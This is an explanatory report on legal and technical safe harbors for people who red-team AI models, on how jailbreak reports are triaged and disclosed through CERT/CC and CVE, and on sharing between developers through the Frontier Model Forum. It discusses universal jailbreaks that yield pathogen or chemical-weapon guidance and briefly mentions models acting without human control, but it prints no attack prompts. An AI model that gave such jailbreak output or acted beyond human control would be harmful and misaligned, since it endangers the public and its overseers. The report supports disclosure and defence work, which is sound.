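The technical safe harbor is looser, since the company would promise only "all reasonable efforts" to avoid penalizing accounts. But it would also have to:

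- refrain from limiting research because the results might hurt its interests;
- run an access program in which independent reviewers assess proposals promptly;
- offer a transparent appeal when it restricts an account;
- restore accounts that it had penalized for good-faith research.

Both would cover any behavior that the company's usage policy forbids, including hate speech and dangerous instructions as well as security holes.

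In return, researchers would have to test only systems within the published scope, report flaws promptly, and keep the details confidential for an agreed period, usually 90 days. They would also have to avoid disrupting the service or invading anyone's privacy. A researcher who came across other people's data would have to stop, report it and delete any copies.

Under the proposal, a developer can give up its own right to sue, but it can't promise that a researcher won't be prosecuted. In some places, knowingly generating certain images is a crime whatever the reason, and Longpre and colleagues asked governments to provide guidance or protection for such cases.

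### How the companies compared in early 2024

Longpre and colleagues compared OpenAI, Google, Anthropic, Inflection, Meta, Midjourney and Cohere. None of the seven offered a full legal safe harbor for research on model behavior. Anthropic and Meta protected only security research. Cohere had no safe harbor but allowed people to attack its models if they immediately reported any prohibited output. The paper's text lists Google as a company with a safe harbor, but its table records none.

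Researchers who lost an account often had no way to get it back. Only OpenAI, Inflection and Midjourney appeared to have an appeals process, and only Google and Inflection gave users any real explanation when they blocked a request.

Longpre and colleagues objected most strongly to a clause in which Anthropic and Meta both reserved "final and sole discretion" over whether a researcher was acting in good faith. If a researcher follows every published rule and reports that a model gives worse legal advice to people who write in broken English, a company that dislikes the publicity can decide that she acted in bad faith, and its promise not to sue no longer applies. Few companies would do this so openly, but a researcher has to decide whether to start testing before she knows how the company will react. They argued that the most important condition of a legal safe harbor is that the company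 doesn't have the only say, and that researchers should be able to justify their conduct in court, against rules published in advance.

After reading an early draft of the proposal, OpenAI responded in January 2024 by extending its safe harbor to "model vulnerability research" and "academic model safety research". The published proposal describes OpenAI's policy as the closest to a full legal safe harbor, but still ambiguous in scope.

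### What developers promise now

OpenAI still promises outside researchers the most protection in writing. Its disclosure page refers them to its bug bounty rules on the platform Bugcrowd. In the November 2025 version of those rules, OpenAI promised safe harbor for research on "model issues", a category that includes jailbreaks, even though it wouldn't pay for reports of them. It also said that the rules override any conflicting agreement, which should help a researcher whose testing breaks the ordinary terms of use.

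The wording leaves it unclear, though, whether research on model responses is protected. OpenAI protects research on model issues only if the research follows its policy. Under that policy, researchers must "test only in-scope systems", and the content of model responses is "strictly out of scope". The sensible interpretation is that "scope" decides what earns a reward and that the promise about model issues still holds, since it would otherwise protect almost nothing. OpenAI could remove the doubt by adding one sentence. Its rules of engagement define good faith by listing required conduct, and they don't give OpenAI sole discretion to decide whether a researcher acted in good faith. They also don't promise to leave accounts open.

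Anthropic's protection is narrower. It says in its *Responsible Disclosure Policy* (2025) that it won't take legal action over security research that follows the policy, but the policy doesn't cover "red-teaming, adversarial testing of our models". Anthropic took the same approach in the public bounty it opened in May 2026. Jailbreaks are out of scope, and the safe harbor applies only to researchers who, in Anthropic's "sole determination", have made a good-faith effort. The clause that Longpre and colleagues criticized is still in force more than two years later.

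Two provisions soften Anthropic's policy. The company will "generally presume" good faith in people who follow its rules, and if it changes the policy, the old version still governs flaws that people have already reported. Neither provision helps people who test model behavior or prevents a suspension. Anthropic invites people to report jailbreaks by email, but it doesn't protect the testing that produces those reports.

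The evidence on Google and Meta dates from early 2024. Meta's safe harbor then covered privacy and security problems in its Llama 2 model, including ways to extract training data, and Meta alone decided who was acting in good faith. Microsoft's bounty rules show that it expects outsiders to test Copilot, but this gives researchers weaker grounds for protection than a written promise would, especially for jailbreaks.

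xAI gives people who find jailbreaks an email address, with no assurance about what will happen to the sender or her account.

### HackerOne's two safe harbors

HackerOne, which hosts bounties for many companies, offers two standard texts of protections that a company can adopt, separately or together, instead of writing its own.

HackerOne's *Gold Standard Safe Harbor Statement* dates from 2022. A company that adopts it treats good-faith security research as authorized, waives any of its terms that conflict with such research, and promises not to sue or report the researcher. If someone else sues the researcher, the company also promises to make it known that she acted in good faith. The statement resembles the legal safe harbor that Longpre and colleagues proposed, but it covers only research into security flaws.

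HackerOne (2026) introduced a second text, the *AI Research Safe Harbor Statement*, on 20 January. It protects testing for any "potential flaw, vulnerability, or unintended outcome" in an AI system. This would cover a researcher who checks whether a recruitment tool favors men, even if she finds no security hole. The statement gives examples of conduct it may not protect, such as withholding findings until the company pays or copying a model to build a competing product. Its exemption from a company's terms applies only "on a limited basis", which is vaguer than the waiver in the Gold Standard.

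Like Longpre and colleagues, HackerOne advises that a company shouldn't decide unilaterally whether a researcher acted in good faith. If the two sides can't agree, it advises them to look to common research practice. It also advises against withdrawing protection retroactively. But neither standard text mentions account suspensions, so a company could adopt both and still ban researchers who test its model.

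New programs on HackerOne get the Gold Standard by default, but companies have to switch on the AI version themselves. Once they do, they can't switch it off without HackerOne's help. Adopters display a badge on their program page. HackerOne describes the Gold Standard as widely adopted, but its January announcement named no company that had adopted the AI version, though it mentioned Anthropic as a customer. HackerOne's record of the disclosure program that Anthropic closed in May 2026 marks it as protected by the Gold Standard and leaves the field for the AI version blank. Both fields are blank for the bounty that replaced it. A blank field doesn't prove that Anthropic rejected the protection, but researchers can't rely on having it.

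The table compares the terms with HackerOne's standard texts.

| Terms | Research protected from legal action | Who decides good faith | Promise about accounts |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, November 2025 | Security and "model issues" | Rules of conduct written by OpenAI | None in the rules of engagement |
| Anthropic, May 2026 | Security only | Anthropic alone | None |
| Meta, early 2024 | Security and privacy, including some flaws in Llama 2 | Meta alone | No appeals process |
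| Google, early 2024 | No safe harbor recorded | Not applicable | No appeals process |
| HackerOne Gold Standard | Security only | Both sides, guided by common practice | None |
| HackerOne AI version | Security and model behavior | Both sides, guided by common practice | None |

### What the law protects

US law gives security researchers some protection that may not extend to people who study model behavior. In 2022 the Justice Department announced that prosecutors should not bring charges under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act (CFAA) over good-faith security research. Its definition of such research covers testing for "a security flaw or vulnerability". That probably includes a prompt injection that steals a user's email but not a chatbot's racial bias. A jailbreak that gets a model to help with biological weapons is a less clear case.

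HackerOne asked the department to explain how the policy applies to AI. In CyberScoop's *HackerOne rolls out industry framework to support ‘good faith’ AI research*, the company's chief legal officer, Ilona Cohen, said that the policy "doesn't necessarily apply to all AI research" and that the department had yet to give further guidance. The policy binds only federal prosecutors, so a developer can still sue under the CFAA. This is why researchers want a promise from the developer as well.

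Copyright law has a similar gap. Good-faith security research is already exempt from section 1201, and in 2023 a petitioner requested a new exemption for people who study bias in generative AI. The chairman of the Senate Intelligence Committee also urged the Copyright Office to extend the security exemption to AI safety. The Library of Congress, which decides on these exemptions every three years, rejected the request in October 2024. The Copyright Office had concluded that the researchers' difficulties came from companies' control over their own platforms, not from section 1201. That reasoning supports one of the researchers' main points, that a copyright exemption would not have stopped a company from closing their accounts.

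The European Union's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, published in July 2025, comes closer to a technical safe harbor than any other official text. Developers that sign its safety chapter promise not to retaliate, legally or technically, against independent external evaluators for testing their models and publishing the results, provided the evaluators meet conditions such as following the developer's disclosure procedure. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and xAI signed that chapter, and Meta refused. However, the code is voluntary. The promise is also part of a scheme in which developers choose which evaluators get free access, so a researcher whom no developer has chosen can't count on this protection.

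In the United States, Klyman, Kapoor and Longpre asked Congress to create a safe harbor for research on generative AI through the Platform Accountability and Transparency Act, a bill originally about social media.

### An uninvited researcher with a dangerous jailbreak

Suppose a microbiologist with an ordinary paid account finds a prompt that gets a chatbot to explain how to make a pathogen more dangerous. She hasn't been invited to a private bounty program. She suspects the prompt is a universal jailbreak, so she tries it on five more questions, and it works each time.

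If the chatbot is Anthropic's Claude, the researcher has been outside the company's safe harbor since her first question, because Anthropic doesn't count adversarial testing of its models as protected research. Anthropic gives participants in its private program a separate version of the model for authorized attacks, but she has been using the public product. Her extra questions made the finding more useful, but they also made her account history look more suspicious, and an automated monitoring system may not distinguish her from someone who wants to make a pathogen.

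She then emails Anthropic, which asks for enough detail to replicate the problem. Her message links her name to six serious violations of the usage policy. Anthropic is unlikely to sue someone for answering its own request for reports, and a lawsuit would embarrass it. But it hasn't promised not to sue. It also hasn't promised to keep her account open, or to restore it if Anthropic's filters have already triggered a suspension. Anthropic would be promising not to report her to the authorities if it adopted HackerOne's AI text, but it has made no such promise. She can apply to the private program, but its rules don't address testing she did before joining.

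If the chatbot is ChatGPT, she has better legal protection. OpenAI's November 2025 rules promise safe harbor for model issues, which should protect her from a lawsuit as long as she follows the company's rules of conduct. She would have to report the jailbreak through OpenAI's model feedback form instead of Bugcrowd, and keep it confidential until OpenAI authorizes disclosure.

Her account is still at risk. OpenAI requires applicants to its biological bounty to have an existing ChatGPT account, so if it suspended hers because of the tests, she could also lose her chance to enter the program that pays for this kind of finding. She could appeal, since OpenAI was one of the three companies with an appeals process in 2024, but OpenAI does not promise in its bounty rules that a good-faith report would count in her favor.

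With either company, she depends on a prosecutor agreeing that a jailbreak is a security flaw. She could avoid most of these risks by deleting the conversation and telling nobody. The developer would then learn about the jailbreak only if its monitoring caught it or someone less careful found it.

### Whether protection would shelter misuse

Developers have good reason to be cautious, because the microbiologist's prompts could have come from a terrorist, and anyone a company catches can claim to be doing research. OpenAI's *Cyber Safety* says that the techniques cybersecurity professionals use for defense can also cause harm, so the company is expanding enforcement as its models improve. If OpenAI had to leave every self-described researcher's account open, it would lose one of its quickest ways to stop an attack in progress.

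This argument is strong against unconditional protection for accounts but weak against a legal safe harbor. Someone planning a biological attack already risks a long prison sentence, so the threat of a civil claim for breaking a chatbot's terms of use adds very little deterrence. The proposed promise would also cover only people who had followed the published rules, so a company could still sue someone who sold a jailbreak or used it to hurt people. A developer would give up some control over borderline cases, and it might worry about competitors who copy its model and call the copying research. HackerOne's text addresses that worry by listing such copying as a possible example of bad faith.

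Protecting accounts is harder because a company has to act before it knows who the user is. One answer is to vet researchers before giving them access. OpenAI does this for cybersecurity through its Trusted Access for Cyber program, and it also selects outside experts for a testing network. But this lets the developer choose its own critics. CyberScoop reported that OpenAI assigns the network's work at its own discretion and that some members may work as little as five to ten hours a year. Longpre and colleagues described a strong impression among researchers that knowing someone at OpenAI helped people get into its access programs.

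They therefore proposed that universities and non-profit organizations vet researchers. Each organization would receive its own access keys, approve its own researchers and answer for any misuse. The University of Michigan has played a similar role for researchers who study Meta's social media data. The developer could still trace each request to an organization, but it would no longer decide which projects were acceptable. However, it could still refuse to work with organizations that had criticized it.

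The other answer is to review suspensions afterwards. Researchers would register their plans in advance, with their names, affiliations, access keys and the sensitive topics they meant to test. When the company's systems flagged an account, staff would check it against the register. They could suspend an unregistered account immediately, but would review a registered researcher's account more closely first. If the company still suspended her, she could appeal, ideally to an independent reviewer and within about 30 days.

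I think this is the more practical answer, because it lets a company stop a suspicious user first and correct its mistakes later. But it would still work badly for some researchers. A month without access can ruin a study of a model that the developer is about to replace, and the proposed criteria favor people at recognized institutions. The microbiologist would probably qualify if she worked at a university and had registered before she began. A hobbyist who found the same jailbreak by accident would not have registered. To help him, a company could promise to review any suspension that follows a good-faith report, and still block the account while it investigated.

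## What happens to a report, and flaws that affect several developers

Software companies have an established routine for bug reports. The security team checks the report for completeness, reproduces the bug, rates its severity, fixes it, tells the finder and publishes a notice. AI developers have borrowed this routine, but it fits model behavior poorly. It is also designed for problems that one company can fix, but many jailbreaks are *transferable flaws*, which work against the systems of several developers.

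### From submission to publication

Suppose a pharmacy chain runs a chatbot on its website, using a model it rents from a large AI developer. A nurse notices that the chatbot sometimes recommends twice the safe dose of a painkiller for a small child. She could report this to the pharmacy, which wrote the chatbot's instructions, or to the developer, which trained the model. Either may be responsible, and she can't tell which.

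Specialists have trouble finding the right recipient too. In *FLARE-AI*, Longpre, Zhu and colleagues (2026) surveyed 12 systems for reporting AI flaws, run by developers, security organizations and incident databases. Many of the AI researchers they spoke to didn't know which reporting options existed, particularly at OpenAI and Anthropic. Developers often have two or three email addresses for different kinds of report, which adds to the confusion.

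The next step is triage, which means sorting reports by urgency and passing them to the right staff. Developers said that to fix a flaw they need to know the model, its version, the product the person used it through, and the person's location, since laws vary by place. Most forms ask only for the model's name, or leave the other details to a free-text box. The nurse may not know which model the pharmacy uses. Only two forms, Google's and the CERT Coordination Center's, ask whether the finder has published the flaw or is about to, although recipients said this was critical for deciding what to handle first.

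Staff then try to reproduce the flaw, and a few attempts may not be enough. If the chatbot gives the wrong dose one time in ten, an employee who asks five times has a 59% chance of seeing only correct answers. The employee would have to ask 29 times for a 95% chance of seeing the error at least once.

Rating severity is even harder without a shared scale. According to Barton-Cooper and Gleave's *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here's How to Fix It* (2026), AI developers grade jailbreaks themselves, often by criteria they don't publish. Gleave runs FAR.AI, a non-profit that tests models for several developers before release. In his experience, developers listen to FAR.AI's findings but dispute how severe they are, and they alone decide when to update their safeguards. Barton-Cooper and Gleave both submit jailbreak reports, so they benefit from high severity grades, while developers benefit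 from low ones because they like to advertise how well their models withstand attack.

In 2026, Anthropic published a shared scale for jailbreaks that help with cyberattacks, together with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other partners. There is no sign of a similar scale for flaws that produce wrong medical doses.

The pharmacy could add an instruction about children's doses. The developer could add a filter, which is quick but may also block correct answers, or retrain the model, which takes longer and can change other behavior. A programmer who corrects a faulty line of code can usually run a test to show that the bug is gone, but the pharmacy and the developer can only estimate how well their fix worked. If staff ask the repaired chatbot the question 100 times and never get a wrong dose, the true error rate could still be as high as about 3%. The flaw may also return when the developer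 releases a new model or the pharmacy rewrites its instructions.

Google argues that fixing problems with model content takes "long-term, cross-disciplinary efforts". Barton-Cooper and Gleave reply that some methods let a developer block a whole class of jailbreaks after seeing a few examples. Both may be right, because blocking a known kind of jailbreak is easier than making a model safe against kinds nobody has found yet.

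In its policy of 20 November, OpenAI (2025) aims to acknowledge reports of security flaws within three business days and to agree on a publication date with the finder after a fix. The policy excludes jailbreaks and other model behavior. When Barton-Cooper and Gleave tried Google's thumbs-down button for harmful content, they received no acknowledgment, could not track the report, and found no place to describe how a jailbreak worked.

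Publication is also easier to avoid. A company that sells software usually has to announce a security fix because its customers must install the update. A developer that runs a model on its own servers can change it without telling anyone. The nurse might ask again a month later and get the right dose, but never learn whether anyone had read her report.

### What AI companies promise in their policies

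The largest study of how AI companies handle reports, *Abuse Risks are Often Inherent to Product Features* (Piao, Li and Woods, 2025), examined the written policies of 264 companies that sell products with substantial AI capabilities, drawn from lists by the market research firm Gartner. It found that 96 of the companies (36%) had no public channel for reporting flaws, and only 48 mentioned AI flaws in their policies. Among companies that provide models, only 8% had no channel, and about half mentioned AI.

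Of the policies that mention AI, 65% give a timeline for responding, compared with 31% of the others. So only about 12% of the 264 companies have a policy that both mentions AI flaws and gives a timeline. The timelines vary widely. Some companies promise to respond within 90 days, and others promise only to respond as soon as possible.

In their policies, five companies excluded some AI flaws because staff can't reproduce them consistently, and two because staff can't patch them. More often, companies said that the flaw had no demonstrable impact or that the model was behaving as expected. Those two reasons depend heavily on judgment. The pharmacy's developer could truthfully say that its model is expected to make mistakes, even though the double dose would still be dangerous.

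The policies don't show what happens to reports, because a company can promise a response within a week and never send one. There seems to be no comparable study of how often AI companies reply to reports or fix the flaws. The nearest evidence is a single disclosure, recounted by Piao and colleagues, in which researchers led by Boucher told the makers of several commercial language systems about a weakness that all the systems shared. The researchers received little response, and most of the companies did not fix the weakness at the time.

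### Three reports of jailbreaks

Two of the best-documented cases went through the CERT Coordination Center (CERT/CC) at Carnegie Mellon University. Since 1988, CERT/CC has taken reports of software flaws, told the affected companies and published notices. CISA, the US cybersecurity agency, sponsors its work.

In the first case, the researcher Dave Kuszmar found a jailbreak in ChatGPT, and CERT/CC notified OpenAI on 16 December 2024. CERT/CC's public note, by Christopher Cullen, has an entry for OpenAI dated 30 January 2025, 45 days after the notification. According to the note, OpenAI had mitigated the flaw, and a spokesperson thanked Kuszmar. This is close to how coordinated disclosure should work, with a named finder, a date of notification, a fix and a public notice. But OpenAI didn't describe what it had changed, so outsiders could not judge how long the fix was likely to last.

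The next case involved more companies and is much less clear. Kuszmar and another researcher, Jacob Liddle, each reported a jailbreak that worked with almost the same wording on several developers' products. CERT/CC's *Various GPT services are vulnerable to two systemic jailbreaks* (2025) lists eight products affected by Kuszmar's jailbreak: ChatGPT, Claude, Copilot, DeepSeek, Gemini, Grok, Meta AI and Mistral AI. Liddle's worked on all of these except Meta AI.

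CERT/CC notified OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Mistral and DeepSeek on 6 March 2025, Meta on 18 March and X, for Grok, on 8 April. It published its note on 25 April. The first five companies had 50 days to respond before publication, and X had 17. The note lists Copilot as affected but has no entry for Microsoft.

CERT/CC wrote that various affected companies had provided statements and altered their services to prevent the jailbreak. However, its note contains a statement from only one company, DeepSeek, and lists the status of the other six as "unknown". DeepSeek replied on 27 March that this was a traditional jailbreak, not an "architectural-level vulnerability", and that it would keep improving its protections. The note marks DeepSeek as "not affected" by Kuszmar's jailbreak, which contradicts the list of affected products at the top. A reader can't tell from the note which developers changed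 their models, when, or whether the jailbreaks stopped working.

CERT/CC considered the jailbreaks to be of low severity on their own, which may help explain the silence. The third case was more serious. In October 2025 Barton-Cooper emailed xAI about a universal jailbreak, using the address the company gives for such reports. He included screenshots of harmful answers, among them redacted evidence of step-by-step guidance on building a chemical weapon. He received only an automated reply. He and Gleave made the case public on 3 August 2026 without describing how the jailbreak worked.

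This is one finder's account, and xAI may have used the report without answering him. But a developer with no record of a reply can hardly claim to encourage such reports. The promise xAI signed in Seoul doesn't explicitly require an answer, so the company may still have kept it on the narrow reading. On the broad reading, xAI had to act on a report this serious, and Barton-Cooper had no way to find out whether it did.

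Three cases can't show how often developers follow through, partly because of how such cases become public. CERT/CC publishes notes on cases it coordinates, but most finders probably write to a developer directly. If the developer ignores them, they may not be able to publish much safely, since the jailbreak may still work. In Stanford HAI's *A Framework to Report AI's Flaws* (2025), Longpre says people commonly either email a flaw to the developer, and it is "never to be seen again", or post it on social media. Developers look more responsive than they are when ignored reports stay private and less responsive when they fix flaws without telling anyone, and nobody knows which is more common.

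Developers may also have a legal reason to say little. Barton-Cooper and Gleave cite legal scholars' warning that a company's record of its model's risks could later help people who sue it for negligence. *Adversarial Machine Learning and Cybersecurity* (2023) raises a related concern, that organizations may prefer not to learn about flaws in their AI systems while norms for handling them are unsettled. There is no evidence that either motive explains xAI's silence. An understaffed safety team with a backlog of reports could also fail to reply, and the person who sent the report could not tell the difference.

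### What the CVE catalog accepts

Security teams refer to software flaws by their numbers in Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures (CVE), a public catalog. If a flaw in a web browser has a CVE number, an office administrator can look up which versions it affects and check whether her staff have installed the fix. The CVE Program authorizes some companies, including OpenAI, to assign numbers to flaws in their own products.

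Flaws in machine learning models have rarely received a CVE number. *Adversarial Machine Learning and Cybersecurity* found a single entry as of September 2022, for a way around a spam filter. *Coordinated Flaw Disclosure for AI* (Cattell, Ghosh and Kaffee, 2024) counted two. It also describes a flaw that Skylight Cyber found in Cylance's malware detector. CERT/CC published a note about that flaw in 2019, but it never received a CVE number. CERT/CC has therefore been more willing than the CVE program to record problems with a model's behavior.

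The usual boundary is between a model and the software around it. Nvidia argues that a model only applies its parameters as trained, and that a jailbreak succeeds because the application failed to detect or limit hostile inputs. Minutes from the CVE Board describe a draft playbook on when AI flaws should get a CVE number. It focuses on problems such as prompt injection and bugs in how software loads model files, and the group that drafted it stressed that most issues arise in applications of AI models. An email assistant that leaks messages after a prompt injection would fit this approach well, but a chatbot that explains how to make a nerve agent would not.

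OpenAI assigns CVE numbers more narrowly, mainly to flaws in software that it distributes. It generally won't assign them to flaws on its own servers, even ordinary security holes, and it won't assign them to jailbreaks or hallucinations. This makes sense if the purpose of a CVE number is to tell people what to update, since users of ChatGPT can't update OpenAI's servers. But people also use the number to recognize that different reports concern the same flaw. Seven developers trying to fix one jailbreak could use such a label, and in the April 2025 case they had one in CERT/CC's own note number.

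The boundary may still change. In Carnegie Mellon University's *CMU Researchers Help Close a Critical Security Gap Across AI Platforms*, Lauren McIlvenny, who directs threat analysis at the institute that runs CERT/CC, said that her colleagues can issue both CVE numbers and notes for AI flaws. The CVE Program's *CVE AI Conference Meeting Notes* (2026) report that participants identified gaps in how the program assigns numbers and identifies products, but reached no clear consensus on how far to change it.

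The CVE Program has made more progress on flaws that AI companies find in other people's software. Under its *Frontier AI Researcher CVE Numbering Authorities (CNAs) Pilot*, a leading AI company that finds such a flaw must contact the supplier before disclosing it publicly. If the supplier can't assign CVE numbers itself and nobody else has assigned one, the AI company may publish an entry after 72 hours. The pilot has no similar procedure for a developer that finds a jailbreak in a competitor's model.

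### The 2025 proposal for coordinated reporting

In March 2025, 34 researchers, lawyers and security specialists proposed a system for handling all kinds of AI flaws. Their paper, *In-House Evaluation Is Not Enough* (Longpre, Klyman and colleagues), identified three obstacles: AI has no culture of reporting flaws, few channels for reporting them, and no legal protection for outside testers. *General-Purpose AI Needs Coordinated Flaw Reporting* (Longpre and Appel, 2025), a summary of the proposal, says that many researchers therefore report nothing or tell only one of the affected developers.

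The proposal starts with a standard report that any recipient could use. It would contain:

- the system concerned and the relevant dates and times;
- a description of the flaw;
- the steps needed to reproduce it;
- the policies that the behavior violates;
- tags that help the recipient decide how urgent it is;
- for flaws in a model's output, a measure of how often the bad output appears.

The last item helps staff who try to reproduce the flaw. If the nurse wrote that she got the wrong dose in 4 of 40 attempts, staff would know that five correct answers in a row are very weak evidence against her report.

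Researchers would follow good-faith rules and in return be protected from lawsuits and account bans, much as in the 2024 safe-harbor proposal. Developers would also set up a system for reporting safety and trustworthiness flaws as well as security ones. People who find flaws could report them anonymously and stay in touch while staff reproduced and fixed them. Many companies offer only an email address, which Longpre and Appel consider inadequate for this.

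The most ambitious part is a Disclosure Coordination Center for transferable flaws. The center would pass each report to everyone who might need to act, including model developers, the companies that host models, app makers and government agencies. It would decide how long sensitive flaws stay secret, rule on requests for more time, and eventually inform the public. The nurse could send one report, and the center would work out that it concerned the pharmacy, the developer and perhaps other businesses that use the same model for medical questions.

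Coordination is both more useful and more dangerous when a flaw affects several developers. If one developer fixes a jailbreak and the finder then publishes it, anyone can try it on other developers' models. But each additional recipient of a report could leak it, and a central store of unfixed flaws would attract attackers. Longpre, Zhu and colleagues acknowledge the risk of a central store and add that small developers may lack the resources to connect to one.

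A slow company could also delay publication for everyone unless the center could set a deadline and keep to it. This seems possible, because CERT/CC published its note on the 2025 jailbreaks with a statement from only one of the seven companies it had notified.

### What has been adopted by late 2026

The standard report is the furthest along. Zhu, Ghosh and Longpre (2026) launched a free online tool called FLARE-AI on 1 July and described it in *AI Needs a Better Way to Report Flaws, So We Built One*. It accepts reports of any kind of flaw in any general-purpose AI system. Users must fill in six fields and can complete up to 30, and the tool hides questions that don't apply. It produces a report that computers can read and suggests who should receive it. For child sexual abuse material, which can be illegal even to possess as evidence, the tool directs people to the authorities instead of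 accepting a report.

The designers consulted 49 experts from 32 organizations, including staff at OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. Their tool is still a demonstration. At launch, it could deliver reports only to a few organizations that had agreed to receive them. Otherwise, users got a list of suitable recipients and had to send them the report file themselves. Security researchers tested early versions with real flaws they had found, which helped the designers improve the form. The designers have yet to measure whether the tool leads to more reports or faster fixes.

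Nobody has built the full coordination center, but CERT/CC already does part of its job. FLARE-AI can send reports to the system CERT/CC uses to coordinate disclosures, and CERT/CC staff decide whether to involve other developers. This gives a finder a single route to several companies, although the April 2025 case shows that developers may not respond publicly when CERT/CC notifies them. Barton-Cooper and Gleave want a clearinghouse that would also grade jailbreaks on one scale and publish how long each developer takes to fix them, since evidence on repair times is missing today.

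In August, Nvidia and an industry group called the Open Secure AI Alliance drafted a rival framework for reporting security incidents that involve AI agents, according to *Open Secure AI Alliance Proposes SAFE Framework for AI Security Incidents* (Mboizi, 2026). The framework covers a narrower field than FLARE-AI, and the two could coexist. But if developers adopt different formats, finders will again have to fill in several forms for the same flaw, which is the problem FLARE-AI's designers set out to solve.

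Developers have adopted the proposals only in part. OpenAI's safe harbor covers some research on model behavior, and its newer bounty covers some safety problems. Anthropic has gone further on disclosure, but only for cybersecurity jailbreaks of its model Claude Fable 5. It opened an unpaid channel for them after the US government reportedly suspended access to the model over one. According to Barton-Cooper and Gleave, anyone can submit a report without signing a non-disclosure agreement, publish the finding after agreeing on the timing with Anthropic, and tell other affected developers.

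The rules are much less open for jailbreaks that help with biological weapons. Barton-Cooper and Gleave say it is unclear whether the non-disclosure agreements in OpenAI's and Anthropic's private bounties allow a finder to warn a second developer. Someone who reports a universal jailbreak to OpenAI, then finds that it also works on Claude, might need OpenAI's permission to tell Anthropic. If OpenAI refused or took months to reply, Anthropic would not learn of the jailbreak unless OpenAI passed it on or someone else found it. Longpre, Zhu and colleagues found little evidence that developers share reports with competitors, although they could be doing much of this privately through the Frontier Model Forum.

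## Sharing between developers through the Frontier Model Forum

A jailbreak that works on ChatGPT may also work on Claude and Gemini, so the first company to learn of it can protect more people by telling its competitors. The largest US developers have a standing channel for such warnings, the Frontier Model Forum (FMF), an industry-supported non-profit that works on serious risks to public safety and national security. Almost everything outsiders know about what developers share through it comes from the FMF.

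### Members and mandate

Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI announced the Frontier Model Forum (FMF) on 26 July 2023, five days after they signed the White House commitments. Amazon and Meta joined in May 2024, according to the FMF's *Publications*. Chris Meserole, the FMF's executive director, named the same six members to a House subcommittee in June 2026 (*Testimony of Chris Meserole*). Ten of the sixteen companies that signed the White House commitments are therefore not members. Neither are xAI, Mistral AI and Zhipu.ai, which made a similar promise in Seoul.

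The founders asked the FMF to identify best practices and support research. They also gave it a mandate to set up "trusted, secure mechanisms" through which companies, governments and others could exchange information about AI risks. This mandate is firmer than commitment 2, under which a forum merely "can facilitate" sharing.

The four founders met the narrow reading of commitment 2 by establishing a forum within a week of signing. The FMF later developed shared best practices, publishing a brief on red-teaming in October 2023 and guidance on security practices and model testing in July 2024.

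### Twenty months from the pledge to an agreement

On 28 March 2025, 20 months after the first developers made their 2023 pledge, the FMF announced that all its members had signed an agreement on sharing information about risks.

The Frontier Model Forum (FMF) explains in *FMF Announces First-Of-Its-Kind Information-Sharing Agreement* that it had spent the past year, since about March 2024, working with members' experts and lawyers to define what they could share and to set up legal protections. The FMF was still getting started in the eight months before that, and it did not announce its executive director until October 2023.

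Members shared some information before they signed. The FMF arranged briefings on work they had already published, including OpenAI's reports on people who misuse its models and several jailbreaks from Anthropic. The FMF doesn't say whether researchers at the other companies heard about the jailbreaks before the public did. If they heard only afterwards, the briefings saved them reading time but gave them no head start on attackers.

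None of this broke the pledge, which had no deadline, but the delay is harder to excuse if the pledge is read broadly. Competitors need legal advice before they exchange sensitive information, but developers released several generations of models while they were getting it.

### What members can share

The agreement covers three kinds of information, which the Frontier Model Forum's *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks* (2026) describes:

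- *Vulnerabilities* are weaknesses that may compromise a model's safety, security or intended function. They include jailbreaks and data poisoning, in which an attacker corrupts the material a model learns from. If Google found that a fake court transcript gets Gemini to explain how to culture a pathogen, it could send the transcript to Anthropic to try on Claude.
- *Threats* are attempts to gain unauthorized access to a model or to manipulate it. Microsoft might pass on the network addresses that a group of attackers had used.
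- *Capabilities of concern* are abilities that could cause large-scale harm, such as helping with weapons, attacking computer systems or acting without human control. OpenAI might warn the others that a model had broken into a simulated company network on its own.

The FMF limits sharing to major risks to national security and public safety. The nurse in the previous section found that a pharmacy's chatbot recommended double doses of a painkiller for small children. Her finding fits the words "intended function", but it does not involve weapons or cyberattacks, so the pharmacy's developer would probably not share it through the FMF. The heading of commitment 2 covers safety risks in general, but developers seem to have no comparable channel for sharing ordinary ones.

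The FMF says this narrow scope brings together teams that work on the same problems and spares them irrelevant reports. That is a good reason to keep reports of rude chatbot replies out of a channel about pathogens, but a weaker one for having no channel for reports of dangerous medical advice.

Members may use what they receive only for nine listed purposes, all tied to safety and security. For example, they can build better filters, write new tests, look for the same weakness in their own systems or create training examples that close a known safety gap. These limits protect intellectual property. If Anthropic tells Google about an unexpected ability in Claude, Google may test Gemini for it but may not use the information to make Gemini more competitive. This rule is hard to enforce, because an engineer who learns how a rival's model works can't forget it when she moves to another project.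 The FMF says its legal and technical systems keep exchanges confidential and protect intellectual property, but it doesn't explain how it checks what recipients do.

Taking part is voluntary. A member that discovers a transferable jailbreak can fix its own model without telling the others, and it has some reason to do so because a rival's public failure may win it customers. It also has reason to share the finding, because the rival may share its own in return and a serious attack with any developer's model could bring strict regulation for all of them. The FMF has not said whether a member that contributes nothing still receives what the others send.

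In April 2025, CERT/CC made public two jailbreaks that affected eight products. FMF members make five of those products: ChatGPT, Claude, Copilot, Gemini and Meta AI. A warning through the FMF could have reached all five developers, but not the makers of Grok, DeepSeek and Mistral AI's chatbot. CERT/CC had begun notifying companies three weeks before the FMF announced its agreement, so this would have been an early test of the new channel. The FMF has not said whether its members shared information about the jailbreaks.

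### The 2026 progress update

The Frontier Model Forum's progress update of 16 February 2026, *FMF Information-Sharing of Frontier AI Threats and Vulnerabilities*, gives the fullest account of what members have shared. The FMF reports that members "successfully shared" the kinds of information covered by the agreement, "from security vulnerabilities and jailbreak repositories to enhanced safety protocols", and that this supported their efforts to make their models safer.

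The jailbreak repositories, presumably collections of prompts that have worked against some model, are probably the most useful item. A company that receives a thousand such prompts can run them all against its own model overnight to see which ones get through, and repeat the test after each update. It couldn't do this with a general warning that role-play prompts are dangerous.

The FMF also used the agreement to write guidance on how models should answer *dual-use prompts* in biology and cybersecurity, along with sets of test questions. Dual-use prompts are requests that could come from either a legitimate user or an attacker. For example, a question about how a virus spreads between cells might come from a medical student or from someone planning an attack. As of February, the FMF planned to say more about the guidance and test questions later in the year.

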